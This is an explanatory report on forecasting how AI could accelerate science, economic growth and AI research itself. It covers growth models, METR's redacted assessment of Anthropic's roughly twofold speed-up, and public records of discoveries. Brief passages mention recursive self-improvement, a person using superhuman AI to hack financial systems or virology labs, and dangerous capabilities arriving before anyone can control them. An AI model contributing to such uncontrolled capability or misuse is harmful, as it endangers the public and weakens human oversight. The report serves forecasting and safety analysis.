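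A forecaster who uses one company's revenue to model the whole economy will make the money loop far too strong. Using GDP to model a single company makes the loop too weak, since a company can grow by winning customers from its rivals. Similarly, one laboratory can double its chip supply by outbidding others, but when every laboratory tries this, much of the extra money goes into higher prices until new chip factories open.

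## Extending the forecast to other sciences and the economy

The example laboratory can test new ideas on a computer. Most other fields can't do this. A drug company has to wait months or years to see how patients respond, and a materials laboratory has to make a substance before it can measure it. Better AI speeds up these fields only as far as it speeds up their slowest steps.

Suppose the laboratory sells an AI system that does desk work, such as reading, calculating and designing, ten times as fast as people. The table applies this speedup to three invented projects in which each step can start only after the previous one is finished.

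| Project | Desk work | Other work | Total with AI | Speed-up | Speed-up if AI is 30 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical theorem | 10 months | 2 months | 3 months | 4.0 | 5.1 |
| New material | 5 months | 7 months | 7.5 months | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| New drug | 3 years | 9 years | 9.3 years | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Making the AI three times as fast again, as in the last column, speeds up the mathematics project by a further 29% but the drug project by only 2%. Knowing how quickly AI will improve therefore helps very little in predicting when the drug will reach patients.

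### Mathematics

A mathematician chooses a question, looks for a proof, checks it and works out what it means for other problems. AI systems can now do much of the search for a proof. If the proof is in a formal language, a program such as Lean can verify every logical step. These checks are quick and take little computing power, so an AI system can discard thousands of failed attempts without taking up anyone's time.

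The results include answers to famous open problems. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) cite OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations of fluid flow, as a sign that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening.

People still choose many of the questions and interpret the answers. They also have to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended problem, because a checker will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. In the example, this work takes two months, so even instant proofs would make the project only six times as fast. But most of this remaining work is also desk work. If AI did three quarters of it at ten times human speed, the project's overall speed-up would rise from 4 to 7.3.

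The number of new proofs can grow much faster than mathematical understanding, just as lines of code can grow faster than finished software. If AI writes a hundred times as many proofs but mathematicians absorb no more than before, most of the new proofs will help only other AI systems. A forecaster has to decide whether such proofs count as progress.

### Drug discovery

Benjamin Jones lists the steps in designing a cancer drug. Researchers identify a mutation that drives the cancer, work out the structure and behaviour of the protein involved, and look for a compound that disrupts it without serious side effects. They then test the compound in cells, animals and people.

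Automation reached the early steps of drug development first. Robots have screened large collections of compounds since the 1990s, and the AI system AlphaFold predicts protein structures. Trials in people still take years, because doctors have to wait to see how the drug affects patients.

Over the same decades, output per unit of research fell by 3.5% a year, according to Bloom and colleagues, so by 2015 the same research effort produced about a fifth as many approved drugs as in 1970. This shows that companies can automate an important step while the field as a whole becomes less productive, though the decline might have been steeper without automated screening. Jones similarly argues that AlphaFold's huge gain on a narrow task does not by itself speed up drug design very much.

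AI could help more by choosing better drugs to test. Suppose a company spends $1 billion for each approved drug, $350 million on finding candidates and $650 million on trials, including trials of drugs that fail.

| Effect of AI | Cost per approved drug | Drugs per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Finding candidates costs a tenth as much | $685 million | 1.5 times |
| Candidates are twice as likely to succeed | $500 million | 2 times |
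| Both | $343 million | 2.9 times |

Doubling the success rate helps more than making the search ten times cheaper, because it also halves the number of trials needed for each success. Neither change shortens the trials. In the earlier example, a drug that AI designed today would still be about nine years from approval, so the benefit would take years to appear in approval figures.

### Materials science

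In materials science, AI has automated the search for promising compounds, and robots have begun to automate the experiments. In 2023 GNoME, a Google DeepMind system, predicted about 380,000 stable crystals. Jones describes GNoME as potentially transformative for finding new materials, because AI can search for combinations that would be hard or costly for people to find.

Laboratories still have to make the crystals that GNoME predicted. In 2023, the A-Lab, a robot laboratory in Berkeley, California, reported that it had made about 40 new compounds in 17 days. At that pace, making all of GNoME's crystals would take more than 400 years. Laboratories could build more robots, but they would also need ways to decide which crystals were worth making.

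The A-Lab's results are also in dispute. Chemists at Princeton University and University College London re-examined its measurements and concluded that none of the compounds was new. The lab's robots could mix and heat powders, but the chemists found that its automated analysis did not reliably identify the products. They also found that the predictions did not account for disorder in how atoms arrange themselves, so some supposedly new compounds were probably known ones.

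This kind of error can cancel the gain from automation. In the materials project, suppose robots do five of the seven months of physical work five times as fast, while people still spend two months on expert analysis. The project then takes 3.5 months, a speed-up of 3.4. If half of the reported discoveries turn out to be wrong, the real speed-up is 1.7, barely more than AI achieves without robots. Even a genuine new material has no economic effect until a company finds a use for it and learns to produce it in quantity.

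### From research fields to GDP

Benjamin Jones describes a "double bottleneck" in which slow steps hold back each field, and slow fields then hold back the economy. Suppose an economy relies equally on two sectors, and the elasticity of substitution (σ) between them is 0.5. If one sector becomes ten times as productive and the other doesn't change, total output rises to only 1.8 times its original level. Health works in a similar way, because a person who survives cancer can still die of heart disease.

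Small changes in growth still matter over long periods. Jones calculates that raising productivity growth from 1.8% a year to 2.6% would make living standards about 50 times as high after 150 years, rather than about 15 times.

Jones and Tonetti apply the same reasoning to the whole economy in their weak-link model, in which every task is essential and the scarcest ones limit output. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of GDP, and nothing else changes, GDP rises by a factor of

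(1 / (1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2% of American GDP. Jones and Tonetti assume that cognitive work, which a person could do remotely with a computer, accounts for about a third.

| σ between tasks | Gain in GDP from infinite software | Gain from infinite cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

Charles Jones's essay contains a similar estimate. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a blog post by the managing editor of the journal that published the essay, replacing all cognitive labour would raise GDP by 19%, even if that labour made up half of the economy's inputs. The formula above gives that result only if σ is 0.2.

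These figures are low partly because the calculation assumes that nobody changes jobs. If the displaced workers moved to the remaining tasks and were as useful there as the people and machines already doing them, the 19% gain in the table would become 78%. The true figure probably lies between the two, because an accountant can retrain as a nurse, but retraining takes time.

### How slowly growth could accelerate

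Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy that keeps automating tasks in both production and research. Automation leads to more ideas, which lead to more automation. They run the model twice, once with machines improving relative to workers at the rate seen in American business since 1950, and once at the rate seen in the computer industry.

| | Machines improve as in business | Machines improve as in computing |
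|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than workers | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Economic growth | 2.5% in 2075 | 6.1% in 2030, 9.6% in 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above trend in 2060 | Infinite before 2060 |

In the computing version, income stays finite if people must always do some essential tasks. If 3% of tasks can never be automated, growth in both versions eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people get better at their work. But in the business version, this limit makes no visible difference for the first 75 years. A forecaster looking at the next few decades can therefore concentrate on how fast machines take over tasks and mostly ignore whether they will ever do all of them.

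The model has a threshold for that speed. As with the loop strength in an AI laboratory, growth explodes if the following quantity exceeds one:

(yearly improvement in workers + automation rate / (1−σ)) / growth of output

If workers improve by 0.5% a year, σ is 0.3 and output grows 3% a year, the threshold is automating about 1.75% of the remaining tasks each year. The business version starts at 1.7%, just below the threshold, and the computing version starts at 4%. Even in the business version, growth approaches 19% a year in the very long run, but extremely slowly. Small errors in the measured automation rate therefore determine whether growth explodes in the model, but not what happens in the next 20 years.

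In his essay, Charles Jones also expects the large gains to come late. As evidence, he notes that American income per person has grown about 2% a year for 150 years, even as electrification, antibiotics and the internet arrived. One explanation is that growth would have slowed without these inventions. If so, AI might also sustain that rate without raising it.

Jones adds that weak links may hasten the dangers of AI even as they delay its benefits, because an attacker needs to break only one link, while nearly all of them must improve before the economy grows much faster. His example is someone who uses an AI system with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

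Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) criticises this work for forecasting too little growth. The blogger, who heard Jones speak, reports that Jones's fastest scenario has growth reaching 13% by 2040, compared with 9.6% in the March 2026 version of the paper. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then, believing that automation will happen earlier than Jones assumes. The blogger also disagrees with Jones about how much constraints will limit growth.

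### The case for explosive growth

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) define explosive growth as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 30%. They estimate about a 50% chance of widespread automation followed by such growth by the end of this century.

Their first argument is that AI turns labour into something investors can buy more of. Suppose output equals technology multiplied by capital, including AI workers, raised to the power b. Output then grows faster than exponentially if

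r + b > 1

Bloom and colleagues estimate that r is about 0.32 for the American economy, so b only has to exceed 0.68, which means that doubling all machines and AI workers has to raise output by at least 60%. Most economists would expect an increase close to 100%, since a second set of identical factories should produce about as much as the first.

The second argument works without any new technology. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth exceeds 30% a year if

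cost of an AI worker < $150,000 × (saving rate)^(10/7)

They estimate that an AI worker costs about $15,000, based on the computing power needed to match a human brain, so an economy that saves 20% of its income, as many countries have, passes the test. But if an AI worker costs $45,000, the required saving rate rises to 43%, and at $150,000 the economy would have to save everything. The $15,000 covers only computing, and an AI worker that lays bricks also needs a robot body.

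Their third argument is that automating many tasks within a few years could cause a large but possibly temporary jump in output. They consider nine objections, including regulation, scarce land and energy, and people's preference for human-made goods. They find none decisive, often because the critics don't calculate how much a given limit would slow growth. But they warn against high confidence, because they apply growth models to conditions far outside the data the models are based on.

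### The case for 4 to 5%

Moll and Imas agree that standard growth theory allows explosive growth, and they show how to produce it with an undergraduate model, but they doubt it will happen soon. For the next 10 to 15 years, they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely and call 4–5% a more reasonable baseline, though not a forecast. They have bet that American growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033.

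They recommend starting with how much richer people will be in 15 years, and only then working out the growth rate.

| Yearly growth | Income after 15 years |
|---|---|
| 2% | 1.3 times |
| 4.7% | 2 times |
| 10% | 4.2 times |
| 16.6% | 10 times |
| 30% | 51 times |

Income that grows 30% a year rises about fiftyfold in 15 years, although the growth rate sounds less strange than the total. Converting one into the other is a useful check on whether a forecast is surprising, but it doesn't test whether the forecast is wrong.

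Moll and Imas argue that double-digit growth depends on five assumptions that must all hold:

- Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that AI makes, instead of on goods and services that still need people or scarce materials.
- Someone buys the additional output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the gain.
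- AI automates research and so makes technology improve explosively.

The argument depends mostly on the first two assumptions. The second is Baumol's point about shifting spending. If AI makes software and legal advice almost free, people may spend the savings on childcare and houses. The fifth is probably unnecessary, since Trammell and Korinek find that automating production alone can speed up growth enormously.

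The two sides' numbers make their disagreement look larger than it is, because Erdil and Besiroglu consider the whole century, while Moll and Imas make no claim about 2080 or 2100. Someone could accept even odds of explosive growth by 2100 and still consider it unlikely before 2040. They mainly disagree about how long the economy will take to adopt AI that can do most jobs.

### Anthropic's scenarios

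Charles Jones moved to Anthropic in mid-2026 and helped build its model of the American economy up to 2030. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* presents three scenarios from the model. The shares of work and the unemployment figures in the table come from Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

| Scenario | Share of work done with AI in 2030 | GDP compared with no AI | Unemployment |
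|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | 1.6% higher | Little change |
| Substantial | 12% | 8.3% higher | 4.6% |
| Extreme | Nearly a third | 32% higher | Nearly 12% |

These scenarios cover most of the range between the two camps. In the substantial scenario, the economy grows about twice as fast as normal, close to Moll and Imas's baseline. In the extreme scenario, growth reaches 15% a year. Anthropic doesn't assign probabilities to the scenarios, and some economists who reviewed the model thought the extreme one was better read as a thought experiment.

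Nearly all of this growth comes from AI doing existing work more cheaply, and very little comes from faster research. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind the scenarios, finds that AI's effect on innovation raises labour productivity by well under 1% by 2030, even in the extreme case. The effect is small because physical tasks hold research back and new ideas take years to add up.

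Korinek and colleagues think the estimated innovation effect is probably a lower bound because the model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation, an omission that more than one reviewer also criticized. The model also excludes rapid progress in robotics, which could remove some of the physical bottlenecks. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a tenfold speed-up in AI research would translate directly into GDP growth over a few years.

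Growth also depends on how much autonomy companies and governments give AI. In simulations by the research organisation RAND, an economy that embraces AI agents grows an average of 3.8 percentage points a year faster between 2025 and 2045 than one that limits AI to tools. But RAND assumes that developers solve agents' safety problems, so this figure doesn't account for the main reason to limit AI to tools.

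### Which assumptions lead to which growth path

Trammell and Korinek compare published models by asking what AI automates and what remains scarce. The table simplifies their results.

| What AI automates | Further assumption | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Nothing else is scarce | Keeps accelerating |
| Production | Land and natural resources keep 5% of income | Steady, but more than ten times as fast |
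| Research | r below one | Slightly faster after a temporary boom |
| Research | r above one | Infinite output in finite time |
| Research | Only so much research can happen at once | Rises to a fixed limit |
| Research | Faster innovation makes each invention less profitable | May not rise at all |
| Both | Resources are not a hard limit | Infinite output in finite time, unless feedback is very weak |

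The second row shows how much even a small scarce input limits growth. If technology improves 1% a year and machines replace all labour, a 5% share for natural resources limits growth to 1%/0.05, or 20% a year. A 10% share would limit it to 10% a year.

In the third row, Trammell and Korinek use an r of one third for the whole economy. Automating research then raises technology's long-run growth rate only from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. The temporary boom could still be large. They estimate that Nvidia's chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers if software were as efficient as the human brain. That many would double the world's research workforce. The number of chips has been doubling every ten months. With an r of one third, doubling research effort eventually raises technology by 26%, and a hundredfold increase raises it 4.6-fold.

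Competition can also hold growth back. A company invests in a new product only if it expects to earn money before a rival replaces it, so very fast innovation can discourage the investment that pays for it. Trammell and Korinek add that research may need information that only economic activity produces, such as how a machine performs in daily use. If so, research can't get far ahead of the economy.

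### Applying the model to a new field

Suppose a battery research project takes 12 months: three to choose a chemistry, two to build test cells, six to charge and discharge the cells until they wear out, and one to analyse the results.

1. Define the result to count. A better test cell, a battery on sale and lower carbon emissions are different results, and each adds steps to the one before.
2. List every step, with its time and cost. Include failed attempts, which account for much of the cost in fields such as medicine.
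3. Find out which steps AI can do reliably and more cheaply than people. Benjamin Jones suggests comparing correct results per dollar. He cites PaperBench, a 2025 test that divided the work of replicating 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 separately graded tasks, of which the best AI system could then do 21%.
4. Recalculate the total. If AI does the four months of desk work ten times as fast, the battery project takes 8.4 months, a speed-up of 1.4.
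5. Find the slowest remaining step. Here it is the six-month wear test, and making the AI a hundred times as fast would still leave the project at eight months.
6. Ask what would speed up that step. More test equipment would let the laboratory test more batteries at once, but each test would still take six months. If AI could predict a battery's lifetime from two months of data, the project would take 4.4 months and the speed-up would rise to 2.7.
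7. Check the output. If the predictions are wrong for a third of the batteries, the gain falls to 1.8, before counting the cost of acting on the errors.
8. For a forecast of GDP, add the time that companies need to adopt the result, and weight the gain by the field's share of the economy. Then check whether other sectors have to improve before people can benefit from it.

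## Comparing forecasts with measured AI progress

AI companies now have enough data on their own progress to test some of these models' forecasts. To do this, a forecaster chooses a baseline period, checks whether progress has since departed from the trend in that period, looks for causes other than AI, and estimates how much of the change is due to AI.

The choice of baseline alone can change the measured speedup. Suppose the example laboratory's capability index rose 8 points a year in 2022 and 2023, 16 points a year in 2024 and 2025, and 29 points in 2026. Progress in 2026 was then 1.8 times as fast as in the previous two years, 2.4 times as fast as the average of the previous four, and 3.6 times as fast as in 2022 and 2023.

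### Finding a change of trend

Progress is uneven, so people who look for a bend in the trend will often find one by chance. A flexible curve also fits past data better than a straight line does, even when the trend has not changed. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) therefore tests each curve on later data. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity on a definite date. It measured how far each curve's predictions were from the actual results over the next six months, then added another observation and repeated the process.

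Progress had sped up since 2023 on three of the four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and one for all other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the test left unclear whether the rate of progress had settled at a new level or was still rising.

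The fourth measure, based on the WeirdML V2 benchmark, showed no acceleration. WeirdML V2 gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Companies have not focused on training models for these conditions. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees, worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) compares progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. Its main measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. The table gives the results as Bot Mutiny's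 *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises them.

| Analysis | Pace compared with the baseline |
|---|---|
| Growth of AECI | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

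METR suggests two possible reasons why the figure for all developers is lower. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that an earlier Anthropic safety document put the estimate at about 1.7, and that adding recent unreleased models raised it to 1.9. Anthropic's public report in August said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the private version of that report gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators.

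Outsiders cannot check the central conclusion. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR says much of the removed evidence has several plausible interpretations, so even the unredacted version might not show whether the conclusion is right.

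METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. During talks with Anthropic, one member of the team received a job offer from the company, which they declined. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledges that companies could deny it access in future if it criticises redactions.

The assessment covers well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a way to score the result. METR considers the link to broader real-world ability uncertain. Progress on loosely specified work, such as choosing a research direction or deciding what a product should do, may have sped up much less. Anthropic's benchmarks are also running out of difficult questions. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

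### Ruling out other causes

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase and other factors for about 0.2.

Factors other than AI probably mattered more when the acceleration began in October 2025. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures, which show that Claude led less than 1% of research and development work in February 2026 and more than 26% in August. AI-led work therefore cannot explain the start of the acceleration, although AI that assisted researchers may have contributed. METR also thinks that factors other than AI influenced the pace in late 2025.

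A new training method could speed up AI progress just as automation could. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that the best AI models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024. That change came almost entirely from OpenAI, which had started training reasoning models on a large scale. Anthropic's rate of improvement did not increase until late 2025, when it also about doubled. Nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic got the same gain from reasoning, only later. Nobody attributed OpenAI's earlier acceleration to AI agents, because agents were still poor then.

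This explanation fits the public scores well. METR saw internal data on the training of reasoning models and still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, but Anthropic redacted the reasons, so readers have to decide how much to trust METR's judgement. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's progress should continue at its new, faster rate without speeding up further.

One unusually good model can also make a trend look steeper. If the example laboratory's index rises 16 points a year and a larger model adds a single jump of 5 points, a straight line through the year's results could suggest a lasting speed-up of about 1.3 times. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) allowed for such a jump in METR's graph when Claude Mythos Preview appeared, and found that a slope 1.63 times as steep afterwards fitted the data quite well. Starting the new slope ten weeks after Mythos gave 1.69. Both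 figures still show a substantial acceleration, which is consistent with METR's view that the jump doesn't explain everything.

Hiring is another possible explanation. Two of the 11 researchers METR quotes mentioned it, and one called it the biggest factor. A third preferred an explanation unrelated to AI, but Anthropic redacted that explanation. Staff growth matters to a forecast only if it is faster than during the baseline period, when Anthropic was also hiring.

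### Working backwards to a tenfold uplift

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra asks how much AI must be speeding up researchers if overall progress has doubled. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, better algorithms have to supply all of the extra progress:

speed-up of algorithms = 1 + (overall speed-up − 1) / algorithms' earlier share of progress

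For overall progress to double in speed, algorithms must improve three times as fast if they used to supply half of all progress, or 2.5 times as fast if they supplied two thirds. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are uncertain.

Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally, so research effort rises with the square root of labour, as at the example laboratory. A labour uplift of four to nine times would then make algorithms improve two to three times as fast. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so Cotra raises the required uplift to perhaps ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about twelve times.

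The answer depends heavily on the size of the overall speed-up. The table assumes that AI accounts for 80% of the speed-up and that half of all progress used to come from algorithms. It leaves out the last step, the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

| Overall pace | Part due to AI | Speed-up of algorithms due to AI | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.08 times | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |
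| 1.4 times | 1.32 times | 1.6 times | 2.7 times |
| 1.9 times | 1.72 times | 2.4 times | 6 times |
| 2.9 times | 2.52 times | 4.0 times | 16 times |

The first and last rows use the ends of METR's range, and the second uses its figure for all developers. An uplift of 2.7 would be much less surprising than an uplift of 10, and it is close to Kwa's estimate of about 2.5 from Anthropic's code output.

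Cotra's square also depends on how much labour and experiments each contribute to research. If experiments account for two thirds of research effort, the square becomes a cube, and the uplift needed rises from 4–9 to 8–27. If σ between labour and compute is 0.5, even unlimited labour can only double the example laboratory's research effort, so AI labour could not make its algorithms improve three times as fast. The uplift needed could also be lower, because METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in compute for experiments. If the laboratory had 1.5 times as many chips for experiments as its old trend implied, the uplift needed would fall to between 2.7 and 6.

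The last step, from 4–9 to 10, is the least certain. If algorithms at the example laboratory improve twice as fast as usual for a year, the laboratory then reaches problems it would normally meet a year later, when it would have three times the research effort. To keep going at double speed, it needs six times its normal effort. If its computing power is no higher than usual, its labour must be 36 times as productive. The next table shows the same calculation for other speeds, with λ = 1.

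| Speed of algorithmic progress | Uplift needed at the start | After six months | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 2.3 | 3.9 | 6.8 |
| 2 times | 4 | 12 | 36 |
| 3 times | 9 | 81 | 729 |

Cotra's tenfold figure corresponds to about five months at double speed. A full year at triple speed would require a more than 700-fold uplift, far above anything staff report. Either algorithmic progress has sped up less than that, or it sped up only recently, or the difficulty of finding new ideas is rising more slowly than at the example laboratory.

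The agreement between Cotra's figure of ten and the staff's figure of twelve is weak support for either number. Reasonable assumptions give anything from about two to several hundred, and METR has found that people who report very large gains tend to overstate them. It is much more certain that labour has sped up more than progress as a whole.

### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google DeepMind attributed the unusually good score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and investment in the organisation.

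A month later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) explains that he meant AI systems helping scientists design, train and debug the next AI systems.

Both statements can be true. AI may do much of the work while progress stays at its old pace, because ideas keep getting harder to find. More frequent releases don't prove that progress has sped up, since a company can release smaller improvements more often. Epoch AI gave Gemini 4 Argon 166 points on the ECI in October, closer to the leading models than any Gemini model had been since February. The score shows that Google was catching up, but not whether this was due to AI labour or to the extra computing power it reported.

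OpenAI has published more about its researchers' activity than about its overall pace. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. The company's computing power had also grown a lot, so AI was not the only possible cause. Researchers also asked colleagues fewer questions on one of the main technical support channels, and one team stopped holding help sessions.

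Agents also succeeded more often at difficult tasks, but people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote. OpenAI believes that agents are speeding up research meaningfully but expects overall progress to rise less than these measures of activity. The task model predicts the same gap when people still set priorities and judge results.

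### The public record of discoveries

If AI speeds up research widely, discoveries outside AI companies should also come faster. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked for a change in slope around January 2026 in public records of software vulnerabilities, mathematics and the efficiency of algorithms.

Reports of software vulnerabilities rose sharply in 2026. At the rate seen through early August, the full-year count would be about 11 times the 2025 total for OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, 2.8 times for the Firefox browser and 2.5 times for Microsoft's products. But the number of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit grew much more slowly. In one company's data, it rose 10% in the first half of 2026, while the number of known vulnerabilities rose 45%. Exploitation could still catch up, because attackers may take months or years to exploit a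 flaw.

In mathematics, METR found some acceleration but had trouble measuring it. The number of combinatorics papers on the main preprint site roughly doubled between January and July 2026, but paper counts are a poor measure of how much mathematicians discovered. AI also helped solve three problems from well-known lists, including one from Stephen Smale's 1998 list of problems for the next century. Since these counts ended in August, AI has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, in 88 hours, as Patel points out. People had solved only one of the seven since 2000. This result strengthens the case for acceleration in mathematics.

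METR found no clear acceleration in seven public records of algorithmic efficiency, which matters most for AI research. The chess engine Stockfish kept gaining about 50 rating points a year, with no gains credited to AI. The contest to train NanoGPT in the least time included five AI contributions, which together made up a fairly small part of the total improvement. Progress in that contest has been steadier since September 2025, but METR could not tell whether unacknowledged AI use was the reason.

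The public records seem to conflict with the finding that Anthropic's algorithms are improving much faster. But AI companies may be spending far more on AI labour than the volunteers who maintain public projects, and they keep many of their discoveries secret. Anthropic also limits how much Claude Fable 5 helps outsiders build leading AI models. So the public records are a poor test of what happens inside a company, but they are evidence against forecasts in which anyone with access to a good model can speed up any kind of algorithm.

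### Forecasts made in advance

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) surveyed eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. They estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration, in which effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

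When the forecasters assumed that AI outperformed human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects, the two groups' medians rose to 20.5% and 18%, and most of the disagreement disappeared. The groups still disagreed about the effects on society. Both thought that growth in physical computing power was unlikely to accelerate much and that better post-training was the most likely source of a rapid speed-up.

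AI progress has sped up, but not yet by as much as the forecast requires. Two years at double speed would amount to four years of ordinary progress, short of the six required. If the second year were instead four times as fast as the baseline, the total would reach six. The survey's baseline covers 2018 to 2024, mostly before reasoning models, while the baseline in METR's assessment of Anthropic starts in March 2024. Epoch AI found that reasoning models improve two to three times as fast as earlier ones, so progress measured from the survey's older baseline may already be close to the threshold.

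A single outcome cannot show that a probability of 8% or 20% was wrong, but it can show which group did better. A common scoring rule squares the difference between the forecast and the result, and lower scores are better. If the threefold acceleration happens, the experts score 0.64 and the superforecasters 0.85. If it doesn't, they score 0.04 and 0.01. With so few participants, neither result would be strong evidence of how well experts or superforecasters predict in general.

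More recent predictions were also low. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. That range is below METR's 95% interval but inside the wider range METR obtained from other analyses. Mowshowitz also considers the actual pace several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress.

### Which models fit the measurements

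Measured progress at Anthropic fits models in which AI speeds up research while people still do an important part of it. It does not show that progress has become self-sustaining. The company kept adding staff and chips throughout, and a feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can still raise the pace when outside inputs keep growing:

long-run speed-up = 1 / (1 − strength of the loop)

A loop with a strength of 0.5 therefore doubles the pace of algorithmic progress, and one with a strength of 0.67 triples it. If Cotra's range of two to three times is right and growth has settled, the loop's strength is between 0.5 and 0.67, below the threshold of 1. Naam's estimate of 0.1 to 0.2 would mean a speed-up of only 1.1 to 1.25 times. METR's central figure is evidence against an estimate that low, but the lower end of its range is not.

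A strict shortage of compute also fits the evidence poorly. If labour could not replace experiments at all, Anthropic could have sped up only by getting more experimental compute or choosing better experiments. This remains possible because the public evidence doesn't include how much compute Anthropic spent on experiments.

The data do not yet show whether the pace has settled or is still rising. Cotra's simplest extrapolation, in which each speed-up brings the next one sooner, leads to superintelligence within a year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The table compares three paths for Anthropic's index, starting from its recent rate of about 29 points a year and an earlier rate of about 15.

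| Path | Points gained in six months | Points gained in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Return to the old pace | 8 | 15 |
| Steady growth at the new pace | 15 | 29 |
| Pace doubles again within a year | 17 | 42 |

If progress returns to the old pace, six months of data should show it. Steady and accelerating growth are harder to distinguish, because they differ by less than three points over six months, and dprkay notes gaps of 1.6 to 1.7 points between what seem to be two versions of the same model. Telling them apart would take most of a year, provided that the benchmarks stay hard enough. Anthropic may already have data that could distinguish them sooner, since METR saw Anthropic's internal estimates of algorithmic progress and its forecasts for a future model.

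## Judging which kinds of research speed up most

METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed covers only well-specified tasks. AI makes some projects far easier than others, and laboratories tend to do more of whatever has become easy. Automation can therefore change the direction of progress as well as its pace. The direction matters for safety because a dangerous capability may arrive before anyone knows how to control it.

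### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve AI algorithms, from broad capabilities, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Only narrow capabilities feed back into AI research, so the condition for self-sustaining acceleration depends only on them. A model that is better at speeding up training code helps produce the next model sooner, even if it is no better at running a hospital.

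Better algorithms also raise broad capabilities, but this effect may weaken over time:

growth of broad capabilities = pass-through × growth of algorithmic efficiency

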